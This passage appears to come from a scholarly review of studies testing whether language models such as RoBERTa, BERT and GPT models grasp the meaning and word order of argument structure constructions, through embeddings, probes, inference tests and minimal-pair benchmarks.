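Deliberate guessing probably does not explain the effect. Reading such sentences aloud at a natural pace takes 1.2 to 1.4 seconds, so participants had to hurry, and only one trial in ten paired a verb with its matching pattern.

The resultative showed no reliable priming. Johnson and Goldberg suggest that its comparison sentences, which contained "on", were not truly unrelated to the verbs, since people say things like "She turned the car on the street". Another possible explanation is a difference in speed between the two groups of participants. One group of 20 people saw the matching sentences for the ditransitive and removal verbs, and the other group saw them for the resultative and caused-motion verbs. If the first group was faster overall, priming would look too large for the first two constructions and too small for the other two,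 which fits the pattern in the table. The average over all four constructions would not change.

Johnson and Goldberg were not trying to test word order, and their sentences differ in more than order. For example, the comparison sentence for "gave" contains "it" and "from", which do not appear in "He daxed her the norp".

### From reaction times to distances

Lebani and Lenci (2016), in *Beware the Jabberwock, dear reader!*, reproduced the effect with word vectors built from corpus counts. They represented each construction by the average vector of its 75 most typical verbs, giving more weight to verbs that occur in it more often. The cosine similarity between a construction and its target verbs averaged 0.32, compared with 0.13 for the verbs of other constructions. Some of this gap is probably built in, because typical verbs help define a construction's vector, as "give" does for the ditransitive.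 The method also processes no nonsense sentences, because it takes the links between verbs and constructions from a dictionary of verb patterns. The study shows that a pattern could get its meaning from its usual verbs, but not that a model can recognise the pattern in a new sentence.

Li and colleagues tested whether RoBERTa-base can get meaning from the pattern of a nonsense sentence. Earlier researchers had imitated priming by fine-tuning a model on the first sentence or by joining two sentences that would not normally occur together. Li and colleagues instead measured distances between contextual embeddings. They kept Johnson and Goldberg's four patterns but filled them with random real words, because invented words might make a model behave unpredictably.

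| Construction | Template | Example | Frequent prototype | Rarer prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ditransitive | he/she, verb, him/her, "the", noun | She traded her the epicenter | gave | handed |
| Resultative | he/she, verb, "it", adjective | She surged it civil | made | turned |
| Caused motion | he/she, verb, "it on the", noun | He registered it on the diamond | put | placed |
| Removal | he/she, verb, "it from", him/her | She drove it from him | took | removed |

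They generated 5,000 sentences for each template, using words that occurred at least ten times in the Penn Treebank, a corpus labelled with parts of speech. They ran each sentence through RoBERTa-base and took the verb's vector from the second-to-last layer. For each prototype verb, they averaged the vectors of its occurrences in four million words of the British National Corpus.

Li and colleagues reason that a verb's contextual embedding captures what the verb means in its sentence. "Traded" was chosen at random, so if its vector is closer to that of "gave" than to those of "made", "put" or "took", something in the rest of the sentence must have moved it there. They attribute the shift to the meaning of the ditransitive.

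### Frequent and rarer prototype verbs

On average, the random verbs were closer to the matching prototype than to the other three, for both the frequent and the rarer prototypes. Both differences were significant at $p<0.001$, but with 20,000 sentences even a small difference would be significant.

With the frequent verbs, the matching prototype was the nearest for all four constructions. With the rarer verbs, it was sometimes only the second nearest. If the four verbs were ranked at random for each construction, the matching verb would come first in all four cases one time in 256, but first or second in all four cases one time in 16. The result for the rarer verbs is therefore weak evidence on its own.

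The average gap is better evidence, because the design balances out some irrelevant differences. Let $d_{c,v}$ be the average distance from the random verbs in construction $c$ to the prototype of construction $v$. The gap is

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{12}\sum_{c\neq v}d_{c,v}-\frac14\sum_{c}d_{c,c}$$

Some prototypes may lie far from every verb, and some constructions may move every verb away from all the prototypes. If these were the only effects, each distance would be a sum $a_c+b_v$, and both averages would equal $\frac14\left(\sum a_c+\sum b_v\right)$, so $\Delta$ would be zero. A positive $\Delta$ therefore means that particular constructions go with particular verbs. A matching prototype that ranks second is not necessarily a failure, because the one ranked first could simply be close to everything.

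Li and colleagues left out Johnson and Goldberg's third group, the related verbs, because "ousted" is very rare. That is a pity, since a vector for "transferred" would reflect the idea of transfer without the ditransitive form. The verbs they used all occur regularly in the patterns those verbs stand for.

### Three confounds and the replies

Li and colleagues discuss three other possible causes of their result. One is that RoBERTa may recognise a construction from its prepositions. Every verb is equally likely to appear in every template, so the random words cannot favour one construction, but "from" occurs only in the removal sentences and "on" only in the caused-motion ones. Li and colleagues reply that the ditransitive and resultative templates contain no such distinctive words, and RoBERTa still matched them with "gave" and "made". They conclude that RoBERTa is "unlikely to be relying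 solely on lexical overlap".

This reply leaves out the other small words. The ditransitive is the only template without "it" and the only one that combines "him" or "her" with "the". The resultative is the only one with an adjective. Someone who saw a sentence's words in random order could therefore name its construction every time.

A few dimensions could dominate the distances here, as in the sorting experiment. Li and colleagues applied the same rescaling, and the gap between matching and non-matching verbs stayed about the same, which convincingly answers this objection.

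They have no such answer to the last objection, that a verb's vector also reflects its neighbours and the syntax around it. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that 87 percent of uses of "give" are ditransitive, so the average vector for "gave" probably reflects that form as well as the idea of transfer. The vector for "traded" in "She traded her the epicenter" could then be close to the one for "gave" because the two verbs appear in similar contexts, even if the model does not represent any transfer.

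They write that "controlling for this syntactic confound is difficult" and suggest using natural language inference instead, for example by testing whether the nonsense sentence entails that the first noun phrase received the second. They left this to future work. A later benchmark, *CxMP* (2026), includes questions of this sort, such as which participant in a sentence underwent a change.

### A model without word order could give the same result

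The verb's vector could contain information about the meaning of the pattern, the order of the surrounding words, or only which words they are. The difference matters for the dispute about word order, but the experiment cannot separate these possibilities because no condition keeps the words and changes their order. Neither the paper's appendix nor Li's thesis adds such a condition.

A simple model shows that the last possibility is a real one. Suppose that a verb's vector in a sentence is the sum of a part $w$, which belongs to the verb, and a part $s$, which is the average of the other words in the sentence, whatever their order. The vector for a prototype verb is likewise its own part $v$ plus the average $s_v$ of its usual surroundings. If the two kinds of part lie at right angles, the squared distance is

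$$\lVert (w+s)-(v+s_v)\rVert^2=\lVert w-v\rVert^2+\lVert s-s_v\rVert^2$$

The verbs are random, so the first term is the same on average in every construction and cancels out of the comparison. The second term is small when the words around the random verb resemble the words usually found around the prototype. "Gave" often has "him" or "her" and "the" nearby, and "traded" has "her" and "the" nearby in "She traded her the epicenter". "Took" often occurs with "from". This model doesn't use word order, yet its random verbs would lie closest to the matching prototypes, as RoBERTa's did.

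RoBERTa receives word order, and its vectors may well reflect it here, but the result does not show that they do. Li and colleagues' statement that RoBERTa derives meaning from constructions "without any lexical cues" is too strong.

A nonsense version of a pair from the previous section would provide the missing condition. "She surged the lamp civil" is a resultative, meaning that the surging makes the lamp civil. "She surged the civil lamp" is an ordinary transitive sentence with the same words. If "surged" were closer to "made" in the resultative, only word order could be the reason, though the neighbouring-words confound would remain.

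Using natural sentences does not solve the problem. Liu and Wu (2026), in *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, took 800 sentences from fiction, 200 for each of four constructions, and ran them through BERT without fine-tuning. The constructions overlapped in the first two layers and formed distinct clusters from the third, most clearly in the fourth and fifth. The tightest cluster was the "way" construction, as in "He fought his way to the top". Liu and Wu see this as evidence that the construction is a distinctive abstract pattern, but every sentence in that group also contains the word "way", which could explain the tight cluster.

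### What follows for the three versions of the claim

Li and colleagues used no labels or shuffled sentences, so their result has no bearing on whether classifiers keep their labels after shuffling. Sinha and colleagues' classifiers had also been fine-tuned on MNLI, where the label seldom depends on the construction. The pretrained verb vectors could contain information about the construction without it affecting a classifier's answer, so both results can be true, even of models with the same pretraining.

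The result is more relevant to the claim about internal representations, which Yu and Ettinger's phrase study supports. Both studies examined RoBERTa-base without fine-tuning. Yu and Ettinger's reversed phrases, such as "law school" and "school law", change only the word order, while Li and colleagues' templates change both the words and their order. The nonsense sentences show that a verb's vector depends on the sentence around it, which nobody disputed, but they do not show that it depends on order in a way that the reversed phrases did not reveal.

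The result also cannot refute the claim that a model is unable to use word order, because a model without access to order could produce the same result. Better evidence against that claim is that BERT learned to classify role reversals after extra training, and that probes tracked a noun's role after it had swapped places with another noun.

### Tests that move the words

Li and colleagues said that their evidence concerned meaning. In their 2023 review, *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models*, Weissweiler and colleagues describe the nonsense-sentence experiment but do not count it as a test of meaning. They conclude that models seem to have learned the form of constructions, and that only their own 2022 study had tested whether models understand the meaning.

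That study was about the comparative correlative, as in "The bigger, the better". In one test, the researchers reordered the words of such sentences so that they were no longer examples of the construction. A simple classifier easily told real examples from non-examples using the average of a sentence's word vectors. In a bag-of-words model, a sentence and its reordering would have the same average, so the classifier could tell them apart only if the vectors reflected word order. The researchers then tested whether the models could apply the meaning of a comparative correlative to a situation, and none did better than chance.

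The review suggests why a model might learn a pattern's form but not its meaning. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting hidden words. To fill the gap in "The bigger, the ___", it has to predict a comparative such as "better", but it can do this without learning that the two quantities rise together.

Scivetti and Schneider (2025), in *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT*, also rearranged words in their study of phrases like "day to day" and "face to face", which repeat a noun around "to". They trained a probe on BERT-base's vector for "to" to separate these phrases from lookalikes such as "sticking plastic to plastic", in which "to plastic" belongs to the verb. No noun appeared in both the training and the test data. By the fifth layer, the probe was right more than 90 percent of the time, while a classifier that saw only a fixed vector for the noun reached about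 68 percent.

They then changed the test phrases without retraining the probe. "Room to room" became "to room room" or "room room to", and two other versions dropped one of the nouns. In layers 1 to 3 the probe often still accepted the altered phrases as examples of the construction. In later layers it mostly rejected them, and it did best at layer 9. The versions with both nouns contain exactly the same words as the original, so the later layers must have registered their order. Sensitivity to word order also grew with depth when researchers scrambled whole sentences.

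The probe had only two possible answers, however, and its training data contained no ungrammatical phrases. It may have rejected "to room room" because the vector was unlike any real example, without having learned the correct pattern. In a related experiment with three possible answers, the probes chose the lookalike category too often, which suggests that this category may serve as a default.

*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses nonsense words, but with larger models. It compares how well they handle grammars built on nested phrases and artificial grammars built on linear position. The performance gap was smaller for nonsense words than for English but remained in every model, so the models still responded to the kind of grammar when the words meant nothing.

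### Predicting the hidden word

*Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions* (Rozner, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) examines RoBERTa-large's predictions rather than its vectors. This avoids the neighbouring-words confound, because predictions are part of the model's behaviour and using them doesn't require interpreting distances between vectors.

They used two measures. Global affinity is the probability that the model gives to the actual word when that word is hidden. Local affinity measures how much one word affects the prediction of another:

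$$a_{i,j}=\text{JSD}\left(P^{i}_{\setminus i},\;P^{i}_{\setminus i,j}\right)$$

$P^{i}_{\setminus i}$ is the model's probability distribution over possible words at position $i$ when only the word at that position is hidden, and $P^{i}_{\setminus i,j}$ is the distribution when the word at position $j$ is hidden too. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

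Their main test involved three kinds of sentence that look alike:

- "It was so big that it fell over." The size caused the fall.
- "I was so happy that I was freed." The release caused the happiness.
- "I was so certain that I saw you." Neither part caused the other.

The word "so" is obligatory in the sentence about size, but a word like "very" could replace it in the other two. A model that distinguishes the constructions should therefore give "so" a high probability only in sentences of the first kind. Classifying sentences by whether this probability was above 0.78 gave the correct answer for 272 of 277 sentences (98.2 percent), and any cutoff between 0.6 and 0.9 worked almost as well. Probes trained on the vectors of larger models had reached 68 to 87 percent on similar comparisons.

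The figure of 98.2 percent includes corrections that Rozner and colleagues made after seeing the results. Of the 11 sentences the rule originally got wrong, they judged three mislabelled and three unclear or invalid. Without the corrections the score would be 266 of 277, or 96 percent, still high. More importantly for word order, a model could often predict "so" from an unordered list of the words, because whether "so" is needed often depends on the adjective. "Happy that I was freed" is good English without "so", while "big that it fell over" is not.

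The result of a smaller test is much harder to explain this way. Rozner and colleagues collected or wrote 31 sentences with more than one "that", such as "I was so excited that I saw you that I told my Mom". The second "that" introduces the result of the excitement, so it should have the stronger link to "so". In all 31, "so" had its highest local affinity with the correct "that".

A bag-of-words model could not do this, because hiding the first "that" leaves the same unordered collection of words as hiding the second. Its prediction for "so" would be the same in both cases, and the two affinities would be equal. A simple rule about position doesn't explain the results either, since the correct "that" is the last one in the example but the fourth of five in another sentence. In a sentence with two pairs, "so thankful that he wept and bit his finger so hard that he bled", each "so" was linked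 most strongly to its own "that". Although the set of sentences is small, these results are the clearest evidence in these studies that a pretrained model uses word order to work out how the parts of a sentence fit together.

Rozner and colleagues suggest that the result also reflects the construction's causal meaning. It may, but a model could identify which clause completes "so" without representing that the clause describes an effect.

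Their attempt to separate the sentences about happiness from those about certainty is less convincing. They had only 40 suitable sentences, and using all 49 affinities between the main words did not separate the two groups. The groups separated when they kept the five affinities that differed most between them, but they had chosen those five using the same sentences.

Other tests covered patterns with open slots. In 54 comparative correlatives, Rozner and colleagues hid each of the 99 single-token comparatives and listed the model's most probable replacements until their combined probability reached 98 percent. For 98 of the 99 slots, at least 99 percent of the replacements were comparatives. The exception was a slot in "The higher up the nicer!", at 86 percent. This fits the review's suggestion that pretraining teaches a model what can fill a construction's slots.

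They also had GPT-4 write sentences with phrases like "automation after automation", using 100 randomly chosen nouns, and kept the 162 sentences that one of the researchers rated as acceptable. RoBERTa generally gave the repeated noun a high probability when the preposition was "upon" or "after", though the second "automation" got only 1.7 percent because the model predicted a date such as "1950". These phrases are probably rare or absent in its training text, so the model has learned something general about the pattern. The test does not isolate the effect of word order, since a model could copy the noun from anywhere in the sentence.

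Rozner and colleagues caution that a high affinity does not always point to a construction. In a sentence about buying a hammer at a hardware store, "hammer" and "hardware" affect each other because they share a topic. A low affinity does not rule out a construction either. "Green Day" has a high affinity with "band" in "My favorite band is Green Day", but the affinity almost disappears when the sentence also mentions a concert, because the model can then predict the name from either word.

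## Inference tests and minimal pairs built on constructions

Asking a model what a sentence means avoids the problem that a vector mixes meaning with syntax, but Li and colleagues left this test to others. Some later studies use NLI questions, which a model can answer only if it can follow the task. Others give the model a sentence and compare the probabilities it assigns to two continuations that differ by a word or two, a method that also works for models too small to follow instructions.

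In *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, Dunn and Eida (2025) collected 100 sentences for each of five ordinary constructions and asked GPT-4 to find examples of constructions that don't exist. Each prompt gave an invented name, such as "the Pristine Exemplar construction", and one example sentence, and GPT-4 had to pick three more out of six. GPT-4 treated pairs of sentences consistently 90 to 95 percent of the time, whatever the name and the example. Some of that consistency is automatic, because with 100 prompts per name most pairs appear together at most once, and GPT-4 can't be inconsistent about a pair it sees only once. But Dunn and Eida found that contextual embeddings also split single constructions into groups that linguists could not tell apart. Separating two sets of sentences, as RoBERTa did in the sorting experiment, is therefore weak evidence that a model attaches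 different meanings to them, which is another reason to ask about meaning directly.

### Applying a rule about two quantities

Models recognised the form of sentences like "The bigger, the better" but failed to apply their meaning. In *The Better Your Syntax, the Better Your Semantics?*, Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues (2022) tested whether models recognised the form by comparing items such as "The harder the two cats fight" and "The harder two fight the cats". From the third layer onwards in BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, their classifier could tell the two apart.

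To test meaning, the researchers gave the models a rule to apply. For example, a prompt contains "the stronger you are, the faster you are" and "the weaker you are, the slower you are", followed by the premise that Terry is stronger than John. The model then has to complete "Terry will be ___ than John", and it is right if it gives "faster" a higher probability than "slower". The researchers generated 144,800 sentences from 20 adjectives, their opposites and 33 names.

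They also varied the items to catch shortcuts. One variant puts the sentence about weakness first, which makes "faster" the more recent of the two candidates. Another changes the rule to "the stronger you are, the slower you are" and "the weaker you are, the faster you are", which makes "slower" correct. This variant uses the same words as the original in different pairs, so a bag-of-words model would pick the same adjective for both rules and always get exactly one right.

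| Model | Correct, original order (%) | Correct, other sentence first (%) | Right on one rule, wrong on the other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 36.9 | 67.2 | 73.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 55.7 | 68.0 | 79.5 |
| DeBERTa-base | 49.7 | 49.8 | 99.7 |
| DeBERTa-XXL | 47.3 | 48.7 | 82.1 |

DeBERTa-base behaved almost exactly like a bag-of-words model. BERT-large mostly chose whichever adjective it had read last.

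Since some words are simply more common than others, Weissweiler and colleagues also tried to correct for each model's prior preferences. They divided the probability of an adjective $a$ in the real context $S$ by its average probability in five contexts $C_i$ that gave no useful information:

$$P_c(a\mid S)=\frac{P(a\mid S)}{\frac15\sum_{i=1}^{5}P(a\mid C_i)}$$

They conclude that even then no model was clearly above chance. That fits the results for BERT and DeBERTa but understates those for RoBERTa-large. With one version of the correction, RoBERTa-large scored 69.5 percent on the original items, 77.8 percent with the sentences swapped, and 69.2 percent with the changed rule. A model that always chose the earlier adjective would get every item right in the first and third conditions and none in the second, and a model that always preferred the same word would average 50 percent over the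 first and third. No single shortcut of this kind explains all three scores. However, the scores come from the best of three corrections and from only 20 adjectives, so they show at most a weak ability to apply the rule.

### Removing "so"

Zhou, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Constructions Are So Difficult That Even Large Language Models Get Them Right ...*, asked larger models about the "so ... that" sentences on which Rozner and colleagues later tested RoBERTa. Some adjectives can appear in two of these constructions. In "I was so happy that I was freed", being freed causes the happiness, while in "I was so happy that I cried", the happiness causes the crying.

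"I was so happy that I was freed" implies "I was happy that I was freed". But "I was so happy that I cried" doesn't imply "I was happy that I cried", because removing "so" makes the crying the reason for the happiness. Zhou and colleagues collected 323 sentences from Wikipedia and Amazon reviews, including 111 pairs in which the same adjective appears in two constructions, and asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 whether the version without "so" followed.

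The models were right about 90 percent of the time when the hypothesis followed from the premise and less than 10 percent when it didn't. They answered "entailment" to nearly everything, as BERT did on HANS, but for a different reason. GPT-4 solved the HANS items in which the hypothesis rearranges the premise. Here the hypothesis keeps the order and drops one word, so these errors have little to do with word order.

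Two further questions were meant to find the source of the error. The first was whether the two parts of a sentence were causally related. Llama 2 answered correctly for only 9 percent of sentences like "I was so certain that I saw you", where neither part causes the other. The second was which part caused which. GPT-4 answered correctly for 79 percent of sentences like the one about being freed and 55 percent of sentences like the one about crying. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

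These results seem to clash with the finding that the probability RoBERTa, a much smaller model, gives the word "so" separates the constructions almost perfectly. Rozner and colleagues think prompts may fail to reveal what a model has learned about a construction, because answering them also takes skills such as following instructions and reasoning about language. Alternatively, the two tests may measure different things, since a model can predict the "so" in "so big that it fell over" without drawing the right inference when "so" is missing. Zhou and colleagues report no human scores for the inference task, and some people might accept "I was happy that I cried" too.

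### Familiar patterns and their lookalikes

Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Beyond Memorization*. They took real sentences that contain one of eight constructions and turned each into NLI items with a template. For example, "He hammered the metal flat" is paired with the hypothesis "The hammering did not cause the metal to become flat", which contradicts it. The 435 items often use unusual words, as in "I brushed my hair smooth", so that a model can't rely on having seen the phrase before.

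A second set of 99 items uses lookalikes of five of the constructions, with the same sequence of grammatical parts but a different meaning.

| Lookalike | Construction it resembles | Example of that construction |
|---|---|---|
| A famous emperor buried scholars alive. | Resultative | I brushed my hair smooth. |
| I introduced her to my boss. | Caused motion | We exported nickel to the United States. |
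| Other units exploded at this complex. | Conative (an attempt) | Marco grabbed at the ladder railing. |
| They're listening to the same podcast. | Intransitive motion | The 23 scrambled to the rear of the sub. |
| I use a mouse with my left hand. | Causative "with" | Samsung flooded the market with advertising. |

Brushing hair smooth makes it smooth, but in "burying scholars alive", the word "alive" describes the scholars' state when the burying happens, a pattern linguists call the depictive. For each sentence that looks like a familiar construction but has a different meaning, one hypothesis states the correct meaning and another states the meaning of the familiar construction. The table shows percent accuracy when the prompt contains no worked examples.

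| | Familiar constructions | Lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 90 | 83 |
| GPT-4o | 88 | 58 |
| o1 | 90 | 46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 74 | 52 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60 | 26 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59 | 38 |

On the familiar constructions, three examples from the same dataset raised GPT-4o to 96 percent and Llama 3 70B to 91. Examples from SNLI did not help either model. On the lookalikes, neither kind of example made much difference to GPT-4o, and GPT-4o did better than o1, which reasons before it answers.

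Scivetti and colleagues think the models give the lookalikes the meaning of the more common construction. For example, GPT-4o answered that "I bought the apples fresh" contradicts "The apples were completely fresh before I bought them", as if buying the apples had made them fresh. If this is the usual error, it is almost the opposite of ignoring word order. The resultative and the depictive have the same order, and only the meaning of the words distinguishes them. A model that treated "buy", "apples" and "fresh" as an unordered set would have no reason to infer that buying the apples changed them. The accuracy figures alone don't prove this account, because a wrong answer could also be a cautious "neutral". But GPT-3.5's accuracy of 26 percent is below the 33 percent expected from guessing among three labels, which suggests a systematic error.

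The human scores measure how often one author agreed with another's labels, and for the familiar constructions the researchers revised hypotheses until agreement reached 90 percent. Ordinary readers might score lower, especially on items about whether apples were "completely" fresh before the purchase. Still, scores dropped 7 points for people, 30 for GPT-4o and 44 for o1, and a few doubtful items can't explain a difference that large. Both models date from 2024, and stronger ones may do better.

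### Teaching the constructions

If a lack of practice caused these errors, training on similar items should help, as it helped BERT on role reversals. Mackintosh, Tayyar Madabushi and Bonial (2025), in *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning*, built ConTest-NLI, a dataset of 80,000 sentences covering the same eight constructions, for such training. They filled hand-written templates with words of medium frequency to make premises such as "The artist filled the gallery with vibrant paintings". Each premise has three hypotheses, one for each NLI label. For each construction, the training and test portions share no verbs.

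They fine-tuned two small models on these items and tested them on the two sets from Scivetti and colleagues. They gave GPT-4o three examples in its prompt instead of fine-tuning it. Scores are in percent.

| Model | Familiar constructions, before | After | Lookalikes, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 | 66 | 33 | 39 |
| Mistral 8B | 49 | 63 | 36 | 37 |
| GPT-4o (examples only) | 88 | 91 | 64 | 65 |

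Training raised scores on the familiar constructions by 9 and 14 points but hardly moved them on the lookalikes. With 99 lookalike items, Llama's gain of 6 points is about six answers. (GPT-4o's starting score is 64 percent here and 58 in the earlier study, which shows how much such a small test can vary.)

Mackintosh and colleagues take their results to show a basic limit on how well current models abstract from examples. Their experiment can't support a conclusion that strong, because the training data contained the familiar constructions but no sentences that look like them and mean something different. Training on thousands of resultatives, in which the adjective describes a result, wouldn't teach a model to read "buried scholars alive" differently, and may even strengthen the wrong reading. BERT learned to reject role reversals only after training on items in which its old rule failed.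 A comparable experiment with constructions would include depictives in the training data and then test on new ones.

The quality of the data may also have limited what the models learned. One of the researchers checked 100 items and found that 99 were genuine examples of the construction and 94 had correct labels. But many of the answers were easy to guess, because entailed hypotheses sometimes nearly repeated the premise and contradictions often replaced one word with its opposite. On such items a model can succeed by matching words, just as it can on most of MNLI.

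### The same words with the names exchanged

*CxMP*, a benchmark by Miyu Oba and Saku Sugawara, holds the words constant while changing who does what, which none of the inference tests described so far does. Its items, about 43,000 in total, cover nine constructions. Each item is a sentence followed by two versions of a statement about its meaning, one plausible and one implausible. The table gives typical examples, with the share of items on which at least two of three native speakers chose the plausible version.

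| Construction | Example | What the statement tests | Human majority correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let alone | He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma. | Who is harder to help | 97.3 |
| Causative "with" | Gianna left Nancy with a receipt. | Who provided it, who received it | 97.3 |
| Way | Mark pushed his way into the room. | Whether he moved, whether it took effort | 98.2 |
| Comparative correlative | The harder you work, the stronger you become. | Which of two people becomes stronger | 100 |
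| Conative | Mary kicked at the ball. | Whether it is clear that she hit it | 67.9 |
| Ditransitive | Mary bought John a gift. | Who gave it, who received it | 100 |
| Caused motion | Mary pulled John out of the water. | Who moved whom | 97.3 |
| Resultative | Mary pushed John awake. | Who became awake | 99.1 |
| Intransitive motion | Mary ran into John. | Who moved towards whom | 99.1 |

Of the 896 items that people judged, the majority was right on 96.65 percent, and all three judges agreed on 83.59 percent. The conative is the exception. The majority of native speakers was wrong on a third of its items, so we can learn little from a model's errors on them.

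A model doesn't have to answer a question. For each version of an item, Oba and Sugawara compute the average log probability per token,

$$\text{score}(x)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, and count the item as correct if the plausible version scores higher. (For encoders, they use a similar score that hides one token at a time.)

The receipt example shows why exchanging the names matters. After "Gianna left Nancy with a receipt", the plausible statement is that the one who provided the receipt is Gianna. After "Nancy left Gianna with a receipt", it is Nancy. A second statement asks who received the receipt, which reverses both answers. That makes four items from one sentence frame, and simple shortcuts get exactly half of them right:

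| Sentence | Statement about | Correct name | Model favours "Gianna" | Model picks first name | Model picks last name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gianna left Nancy with a receipt | provider | Gianna | right | right | wrong |
| Nancy left Gianna with a receipt | provider | Nancy | wrong | right | wrong |
| Gianna left Nancy with a receipt | receiver | Nancy | wrong | wrong | right |
| Nancy left Gianna with a receipt | receiver | Gianna | right | wrong | right |

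A bag-of-words model also gets exactly two right, whatever it has learned about the individual words. The first two sentences contain the same words, so it must favour the same provider for both, and the same goes for the receiver. A model that gets all four right has used the order of the names.

Swapping the names of the giver and the receiver changes a sentence's word order but not its words, so these tests isolate the effect of order. The random-word experiment of 2022 could not do this, because its patterns also differed in their function words. The tests also measure how a model uses the order, since the score depends on its predictions about who gave and who received.

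Success on the items with exchanged names is good evidence that a model uses word order to assign roles, but weaker evidence that it knows what each construction contributes. In the causative with "with", the ditransitive, the caused motion, the resultative and the intransitive motion, the first person named is always the one who gives, causes or moves. A model could therefore solve all five with the general rule that the first person named acts and the second is affected. Adding sentences like "Gianna got a receipt from Nancy", where the first person named receives something, would catch a model that relied on this rule.

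### Model size and the course of training

Models trained on amounts of text similar to what a child hears scored near chance on *CxMP*. In Pythia, a family of ten open decoders from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, scores on most constructions began to rise at about 1.4 billion. Scores on "let alone" and the comparative correlative improved substantially only in the larger models. Scores on the "way" construction rose and fell without a trend, and those on the conative did not improve with size.

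Factors other than size also affect the scores. RoBERTa-large, with 355 million parameters, scored 67.4 percent, while Pythia, with 410 million, scored 54.4 percent, although Pythia's training data were about five times larger. Oba and Sugawara suggest that an encoder may combine form and meaning more easily because it sees the words on both sides of a gap. Training Llama 3.1 to follow instructions raised its scores on the argument structure constructions but lowered them on "let alone" and the comparative correlative.

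GPT-5 interpreted most of the constructions correctly, whereas open models with 70 billion parameters still failed on some of them. The human results show that the items are sound, so GPT-5's success is probably real, but part of its lead may come from how the benchmark was made and how GPT-5 was tested. A version of GPT-5 wrote the sentences, and the researchers dropped any pair of sentence and statement that a language model judged inconsistent. GPT-5 also chose between two options in a prompt, because its probabilities aren't available.

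The researchers also tracked the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 through training, using saved copies that the developers had published. On a test of grammatical acceptability, both versions reached about 80 percent by 50 billion tokens and then barely improved, but their scores on constructional meaning kept rising until the end of training, at 4 to 5 trillion tokens.

To detect shortcuts, they measured the gap between a model's scores on original sentences and on those with the two people exchanged, and the gap between its scores on the two kinds of statement. Both gaps were small at first, grew, and shrank again late in training. The models probably start by guessing, then adopt rules such as choosing the nearest name, and finally use the whole sentence. As expected, the gap from exchanging the people was most visible with common nouns, because "The teacher taught the student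 English" becomes unlikely when the nouns change places, while a sentence with "Gianna" and "Nancy" stays equally plausible.

### Scales in "let alone" sentences

Other researchers argue that some of the models' failures come from the test items. Earlier tests of "let alone" used sentences such as "I couldn't lift the orange crate, let alone the green crate". Colour doesn't affect weight, so the reader has to infer from the construction alone that the green crate is heavier. The *CxMP* item about helping Lisa and Emma requires the same kind of inference. People manage such items easily, but a model might understand "let alone" and still fail to rank the crates by weight.

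Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, used adjectives with an obvious scale. For example, "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" implies that the tiny rock is easier to lift. They wrote about 3,500 pairs for each of "let alone", "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind", and tested 36 models.

World knowledge alone would make a model expect that tiny rocks are easier to lift. To remove this advantage, they compared each sentence with a control in which "or" replaces "let alone". Let $T_{+}$ be the plausible continuation ("Lifting a tiny rock is easier ...") and $T_{-}$ the implausible one. The preference after a sentence $S$ is

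$$\Delta(S)=\log p(T_{+}\mid S)-\log p(T_{-}\mid S)$$

A model gets the item right if $\Delta$ is larger after "let alone" than after "or". For example, if $\Delta$ is 1.0 after "or" and 1.4 after "let alone", the construction has moved the model in the right direction.

They also reversed the adjectives. "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one" contains the same words but implies, against common sense, that the tiny rock is harder to lift. Here $\Delta$ should be smaller after "let alone". A fall from 1.0 to 0.7 counts as correct, even though the model still assigns the sensible continuation a higher probability. For a bag-of-words model, $\Delta$ would shift by the same amount in both orders, so the model would get one right and the other wrong.

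Nearly all models with fewer than about 400 million parameters scored at or below chance on meaning, although even the smallest did well on tests of the construction's form. Several larger models scored above 90 percent. The best were Pythia with 12 billion parameters and two models from the Ettin family, an encoder with about 400 million and a decoder with about 1 billion. None of the models trained on human-scale amounts of text scored above chance on meaning.

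Pythia's accuracy on the reversed sentences rose during training much as it did on the sensible ones, but ended somewhat lower. Pythia therefore uses the order of "tiny" and "huge" around "let alone" to change its expectations, even when this goes against what it has learned about rocks. This is impressive because "let alone" is rare, occurring about 4,300 times per billion tokens in OLMo 3's pretraining data. But the measure counts any shift in the right direction, however small, so 90 percent accuracy doesn't mean that the model would answer a direct question correctly. The Ettin models relied more on plausibility than Pythia did, especially early in training.

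Pythia mastered the grammar of these constructions early and their meaning much later, the same order as in *CxMP*. Gains in meaning correlated with gains on a test of physical relations between objects (0.48), but hardly at all with gains in grammar. Scivetti and colleagues point out that a correlation can't show whether learning about the world helps a model learn the construction.

### Sentences made of pseudowords

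When test sentences use real words, there is always some doubt about how much of the meaning comes from the construction. Oba and Sugawara therefore replaced the content words in four constructions with pseudowords, invented strings that follow English spelling, but kept words like "the" and endings like "-ed". They gave the items to Llama 3.1 70B. This style of test sentence comes from a 2006 experiment in which Edward Kako asked people about sentences such as "The rom gorped the blickit to the dax".

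Llama's scores fell sharply, to slightly above chance, on the ditransitive, resultative, caused-motion and intransitive-motion constructions. They fell less on the two motion constructions, whose sentences keep a preposition. A preposition can suggest movement without any help from word order, so scores slightly above chance are not clear evidence that the model used the pattern. The model appears to need familiar words to determine who did what.

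Oba and Sugawara acknowledge that sentences with pseudowords are unnatural and may underestimate what models can do. A model also has to split an unknown string into pieces it has rarely seen together, which can disturb its predictions about the rest of the sentence. Li and colleagues used real words to avoid this problem.

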